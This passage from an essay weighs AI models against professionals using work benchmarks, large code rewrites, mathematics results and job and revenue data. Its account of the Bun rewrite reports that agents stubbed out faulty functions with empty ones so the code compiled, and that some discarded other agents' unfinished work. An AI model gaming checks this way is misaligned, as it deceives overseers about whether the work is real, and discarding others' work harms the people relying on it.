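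Finley and colleagues don't report how professionals would do. If a professional had an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 47 criteria, they would pass only 24% of the time (0.97⁴⁷), the same as Opus 5.5. Independence is unrealistic, and so are equal chances, since a good analyst would surely notice a holding a hundred times too large more often than a missing footnote. Still, without a score for people, 24% could mean that the model is far behind professionals or that hardly anyone meets all the criteria.

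This explains much of the difference between the results. A model only has to match one professional's work, faults included, on GDPval, whereas on DAYJOB it has to meet every requirement the rubric's writers thought of. The rest of the gap probably reflects a real weakness at working out what a short request requires, which also made GPT-5 do worse on GDPval when the requests were shortened.

### Tests at the edge of what models can do

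*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of work and is deliberately difficult. Its makers worked with over 250 industry experts to develop more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields. At launch, AI systems fully completed about a quarter of tasks overall and, on average, less than 1% of the hardest group, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Yiyou Sun, one of the test's makers, said the aim was to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

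OpenAI reported 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%, according to the software company Vellum. OpenAI's July table also gives 46.9% for the older GPT-5.5, so OpenAI seems to use a more generous measure than the share of tasks fully completed, and progress was probably slower than these numbers suggest. The published scores cover only AI systems, not professionals.

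*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, introduces a test of eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and trading. Kan and colleagues expect these fields to bring in the most AI revenue. In November 2026 the best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Some scores in biology and cybersecurity are low because safety filters stop certain models from attempting the work. GDPx also ranks models without a human score. Kan and colleagues say that it is difficult to write finance tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, and that making sure a task is hard "for the right reasons" requires expertise.

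*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead built 130 tasks from the duties that workers most wanted to hand over to AI, based on a survey of more than 1,500 people. The researchers then had several AI agents attempt each task repeatedly, and kept only tasks on which the combined attempts met over 90% of the rubric. Some model could therefore do nearly every part of a task, but no model could do it all reliably. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. This ranking has no human score either.

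Professionals can also run much smaller tests by trying AI on their own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher counts a task as complete only if the result is good enough to use. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. OpenAI's browsing agent transferred part of it to one site but botched the footnotes. The researcher estimated a 10% chance that an AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026, even very slowly. The test covers only a handful of tasks from one person's job, but the person judging them knows what the job requires.

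### When professionals take the same test

Microsoft tested generalist physicians and its AI system, MAI-DxO, on the same simulated patients, which gave the study a human score for comparison. The physicians and the system asked questions and ordered tests until they were ready to make a diagnosis. The company published the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes it.

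| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The journal's cases are famously difficult, and in practice a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. The second row, which covers ordinary emergencies, is therefore the more useful comparison. The doctors were wrong about half the time, so the model's score of 80% is better than it might look without a human score for comparison.

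This result is much stronger evidence than a rubric score alone that AI can match professionals at a demanding task, because the system had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. GDPval leaves that kind of choice out. However, diagnosis is only one part of emergency medicine. It would also be rash to conclude that emergency doctors misdiagnose half their patients, since a simulated case probably suits a language model better than a doctor who is used to watching how a patient breathes.

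### How far to trust the scores

These tests cover very little of the economy. In Mercor's map of 29 tests, only 208 of 923 American occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions. Those 208 occupations have 924 covered tasks in total, an average of between four and five each, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. For example, the tests cover lawyers' work well but barely cover the work of legal secretaries or court clerks. The map somewhat exaggerates the gap in coverage, partly because Mercor limited how many tests it included from any one field.

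Tests of real work often use tasks that are unusually hard for models. Mercor used language models to make the tasks in APEX-Agents harder, and GDPx looks for work that the best models usually fail. Suppose a job consists of 100 equally common tasks and a model does 80 of them well. The model might score only 10% on a test built from the other 20, although it can do 82% of the job's tasks. Such a test is good for tracking progress, but it can't be used to estimate how much of a job a model can do.

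Marking is another source of error. Finley and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to mark DAYJOB, and a later Claude model scored highest. Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favour their own answers. That bias probably matters less when a judge checks for a specific figure than when it chooses the better of two reports. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agrees with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which human graders agree with one another. OpenAI still prefers human graders for its main results.

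Automatic checks can also pass work that fails the task. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software test. One task is to write a program that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six checks confirm that the program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list, so a program that uploaded invented users could pass. Hua and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 tasks, work that altered the source data could pass every check. This error inflates scores, whereas requiring a model to meet all of 50 criteria lowers them, so flaws in the tests can make models look either better or worse than they are.

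The test makers also have differing commercial interests. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI all sell training data, and 14 specialised data companies helped to build GDPx. A low score on a data company's test helps to advertise more of its tasks. OpenAI sells models and gains from high scores on GDPval, although a rival's model scored highest in the first results it published. OpenAI, Mercor and Surge AI have all made tasks public, so outsiders can check some of the work.

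But publishing tasks makes it easier to train for the test. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes giving an experimental version of GPT-5 additional training to see whether its GDPval score would rise, and it did. A developer can also order thousands of similar tasks from the same professions instead of copying the published ones. Kimi-K2.7 gained 18 points on GDPval by training on other people's documents, mostly because it learned not to fail completely. Such improvements are real and would benefit a customer with similar work, but the model may not have improved as much at the other tasks in an occupation, including the three-quarters or more that no test covers.

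The rise in GDPval scores from 47.6% to 84.9% is therefore good evidence that models have become better at the kind of work GDPval contains. It's less clear how much of this improvement carries over to work that nobody has written up as a task. The Remote Labor Index offers a partial check because it keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. Its best score rose by less than two points in about the same period. However, the index consists largely of visual and audio work, a known weakness of current models, so slow progress on it doesn't mean slow progress in accounting.

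### Which kind of parity the tests measure

All these tests set separate tasks, so the most they can measure is task parity. Without professionals' results, they can't show even that.

| Test | Best reported score | Compared with professionals? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 84.9% won or tied (by May 2026) | Yes, with the task writer's own work | Task parity |
| Remote Labor Index | 4.17% (mid-2026) | Yes, with work that succeeded | Task parity on whole projects, by a strict standard |
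| Microsoft's diagnosis study | 83% and 80% (October 2026) | Yes, physicians scored 36% and 47% | Task parity in simulated diagnosis |
| GDPval-AA | 1,866 points (November 2026) | No | Rank among models |
| APEX-Agents | 30% (February 2026) | Experts did some tasks, for timing | Success on set tasks |
| DAYJOB | 24.7% and 23.9% (September 2026) | No | Success on set tasks with brief requests |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% (September 2026) | No published score | Success on set tasks |
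| JobBench | 45.9% (May 2026) | No published score | Success on tasks workers want to delegate |
| GDPx | 12% (November 2026) | No published score | Success on tasks chosen for difficulty |

DAYJOB comes closest to testing job parity, because a model has to notice that a colleague's question rests on a mistake. But every task starts afresh, and the model can't ask the colleague anything. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored perfectly on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, people would still plan the work, delegate it and check the results, much as programmers now do with coding agents. A test of job parity would have to keep the same model in the same office for months, with its earlier mistakes still in the files. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes ClawMark, a test that goes a little way in this direction, with work that lasts several simulated days and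 systems that change during that time.

*Continual Learning Exam* is aimed at learner parity. It gives a model a series of connected professional assignments, so experience from early ones can help with later ones. To establish parity, researchers would also need to give the series to newly hired professionals and compare how quickly the model and the professionals improve, because a model might start well ahead and still be behind by the tenth assignment.

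## Software and mathematics, where this training has gone furthest

If expert examples and automatic feedback can bring models to a professional level in any field, they should do so in software and mathematics. Programmers have published an enormous amount of their work, and a computer can check much of it in seconds. A model may do badly at accountancy because it had too few real files to learn from or because its work was graded carelessly. Both problems are much smaller in software, so failure there would count against the method itself.

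### What the models trained on

Leading developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders know more about the kinds of material they use than the amounts. The most obvious source is public code. Patel compares a model learning to program with a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, before becoming competent. A repository usually records each change to a program, often with the reason and a new test, so it preserves the kind of intermediate step that published accounts leave out.

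That history can also supply practice tasks. Suppose a free loan calculator rounded payments wrongly until a programmer fixed it and added a test with three sample loans. An AI developer can undo the fix, ask a model to repair the calculator, and reward it if the repaired calculator passes the test. The developer doesn't have to hire anyone. When Patel asked in May 2025 why models had improved so much faster at software than at everything else, Douglas said part of the reason was that software is "very verifiable". A computer can check whether code compiles and passes its tests, whereas judging an essay takes taste.

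AI developers still pay experts for work that old repositories don't cover, including environments like Mechanize's and tests that a model can't easily cheat on. Models' progress in software therefore comes from both free material and paid expertise, and outsiders can't tell how far the free material alone would have taken them.

### Douglas's forecast, one year on

In the same interview, Douglas predicted that some time between the end of 2025 and May 2026, AI agents would be able to do either nearly a full day of a junior engineer's work or about two hours of competent, independent work.

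METR has the most useful measurements for checking this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's success rate as the tasks get longer for people. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people, so the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works.

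GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, as about 12 hours. But an engineer who got only half of their tasks right wouldn't seem very competent, and GPT-5 reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

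GPT-5's two figures are enough to sketch its curve. One common form is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, *b* comes to about 0.81. The table assumes that the curve for Opus 4.6 is equally steep.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
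|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 78% | 93% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 58% |

On this rough estimate, Douglas's prediction about a couple of hours of competent work came true months early. Whether his prediction about a full day also came true depends on the success rate expected of a junior engineer.

METR's hours come from people with about five years' experience on average who were new to the code, like a contractor in the first week of a job. An engineer who already knew the code would usually be quicker. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole.

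METR's measure stopped being useful at about the time the forecast period ended, because its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reportedly reached that limit by May 2026. For longer projects, the best evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own work.

### Two rewrites, and what the engineers did

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and their mistakes caused leaks and crashes. In May 2026 Bun's creator had AI agents translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler catches many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation, which took 11 days and used up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 at once. At Anthropic's usual prices, the computing would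 have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation. Two more saw only the changes and looked for reasons they were wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. None of the code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. After fixing these, the agents worked on passing Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they ran unchanged on the new version. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

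Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, then spent about three hours working out rules with Claude. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. After that, Sumner mostly watched for problems and changed the agents' instructions. Some agents disrupted others with commands that set aside or discarded unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. When told to get everything to compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. Before accepting the new version, Sumner checked that the tests had run.

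The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line of code that looks the same in both languages but that Rust leaves out of the released version, so the version programmers use for testing worked while the released one failed in certain cases. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and so has an interest in the result. The port also needed an engineer who knew Bun intimately and could organise dozens of agents. Willison (2026), who writes about programming, called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

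GitHub's project took longer but involved less disruption. The company rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. He put the cost at about $120,000 for the AI plus three weeks of his own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

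GitHub advertised its rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects it to other programs. But nobody read all 800,000 lines. The team added the new code in 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026), and kept releasing new versions throughout.

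Rewrites suit agents unusually well. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as a specification, so the agents can compare their version with it. They still tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. With a new product, no test can settle whether a feature should exist. The two projects are strong evidence that agents can complete enormous tasks when an engineer has defined them well, but weaker evidence that agents can do the whole job as well as an engineer, because engineers chose the projects, noticed when they were going wrong and decided when they were finished.

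Tibo Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, expects engineers to concentrate on these decisions. According to Long's *Codex head Tibo*, a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, Sottiaux thinks AI already checks code for errors and security flaws better than people do, and will take over that work. Engineers would agree on what each part of a system must do and leave the code inside it to agents, but they would still have to discuss whether the work was worth doing. Sottiaux has a commercial interest in this prediction because OpenAI sells Codex, but Sumner and Toub describe a similar division of labour.

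### Mathematics

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer checked each step of the proof.

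This took a great deal of expert-written mathematics if we count the textbooks and papers used in pretraining, which mathematicians wrote for one another over many years. It is much less clear how much additional material developers commissioned.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions, and in mathematics it may not even need answers if a model writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A developer can then give the model an unproved statement and reward it for any valid proof. Nobody could have shown Claude a worked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so whatever it contributed went beyond imitating an example.

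Greenblatt has the impression that Anthropic doesn't hire many mathematicians to label data, which is consistent with this account. But companies could have bought more problems than outsiders know about, and mathematicians on their staff may have designed much of the training. The results are stronger evidence that models can surpass their examples than that developers could have managed without experts.

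### Whether cheap checking explains the difference

Enough data and feedback may produce expert performance in any field, and software and mathematics may simply have got both first. In that case, law and finance would follow once developers had bought enough tasks and written good enough rubrics. Alternatively, software and mathematics may be special because their work is so easy to check, in which case spending more on examples elsewhere would bring much smaller gains.

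The port of Bun gives an idea of how much money automated tests can save. The agents recorded about 6,500 changes. If a person had spent an hour reviewing each one at $150 an hour, the reviews would have cost about $975,000, nearly six times the price of the computing. Much of a credit memo can't be checked by running tests, so a developer has to pay analysts to check it or accept the flaws of an AI grader.

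Results in other fields are much weaker, though differences between the tests exaggerate the gap. In late 2026 the best models still failed most finance tasks on DAYJOB and most law and finance tasks on GDPx. But both tests are very hard, and software isn't easy on GDPx either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra took the overall lead in late November despite doing badly on the software tasks.

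Testing models on Epoch AI's own work allows them to be compared with a human standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

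It is hard to isolate one cause by comparing fields, because software also has more public data, more paying customers and developers who understand the work themselves. METR's results allow a cleaner comparison, since they cover different kinds of work within AI research. In June 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, the model judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. In November 2026, METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", and based this judgment mainly on a single benchmark and information from Anthropic.

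METR added more tasks that require judgement to its measurements that month, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

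This suggests that the ability to check answers explains the progress, but the supply of data may also have contributed. Repositories contain countless repaired bugs but very few records of how a researcher decided which question to ask. Fields with only one of these advantages help separate their effects. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go without studying any human games, because the rules always determined who had won. Fiction, by contrast, has a vast supply of published examples but no reliable way to score a new story. In 2025 Douglas thought AI would probably help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel, because the scientific work has more steps that someone can verify.

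However, models do improve at work that is hard to score. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for Mollick's newsletter. Mollick saw creativity, judgement and playfulness in the video it made from that one request, but found that the model still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. GPT-5.5's results on GDPval also show that models can match professionals on reports and slides that no program can fully check.

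Progress in code doesn't automatically carry over to office work. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model equalled Claude Fable 5 at programming for less than half the cost. On office work, it gained about 80 rating points over its predecessor on a test of projects lasting several weeks but lost about 80 on GDPval-AA, which means losing about 61% of comparisons with the older model on that test. Strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in code either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

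Easy, reliable checking probably matters more than the number of examples, and how easily work can be checked is a matter of degree. A lawyer can check a citation in a minute, and an accountant can confirm that two totals agree. Developers can probably bring models to a high standard on these parts of the work, as they did in software. It is much harder to check whether a contract will protect a client in a dispute five years from now, and more example contracts won't make that easier.

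### Jobs and revenue

Better test results don't necessarily mean fewer programming jobs. Bun's port would have taken three engineers a year, but Sumner says the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its bugs. GitHub likewise considered its rewrite unaffordable without agents, so neither project took work from a team that would otherwise have done it.

The effect on hiring depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours what the others reached in eight. If all software work sped up this much, a firm would need 45% fewer engineering hours for the same output, and it would need more engineers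 only if it wanted more than 1.8 times as much software. The speedup on ordinary work is probably smaller, because this task had a clear measure of success.

Patel's bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 depends largely on AI making their work more valuable. He could win even if the jobs changed a great deal. For example, a firm might hire more people like Sumner to direct agents and fewer graduates to fix routine bugs, which would make it harder for graduates to gain Sumner's experience.

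Employment has declined more clearly in call centres, although their work is much harder to check than code. Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. The decline isn't universal. The Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

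Job losses are a poor guide to where models have come closest to matching professionals. A company may be able to replace call-centre staff with a model that is worse at the job, if the model is cheap and most customers ask simple questions. But a better programming model can make it worthwhile to start projects that need more engineers.

Revenue is more direct evidence that customers find the models useful. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Patel forecast in December 2025 that AI models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030.

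The two companies would need to grow by only 19% a year to reach $200 billion by the middle of 2030, so the low end of Patel's range now looks too cautious. Reaching $900 billion would take about 73% a year. But $100 billion from customers worldwide is only about 0.6% of what American workers earn in a year. Customers can pay that much for help with parts of many jobs, so the revenue is consistent with Patel's view that models can be enormously useful long before they can do most jobs on their own.
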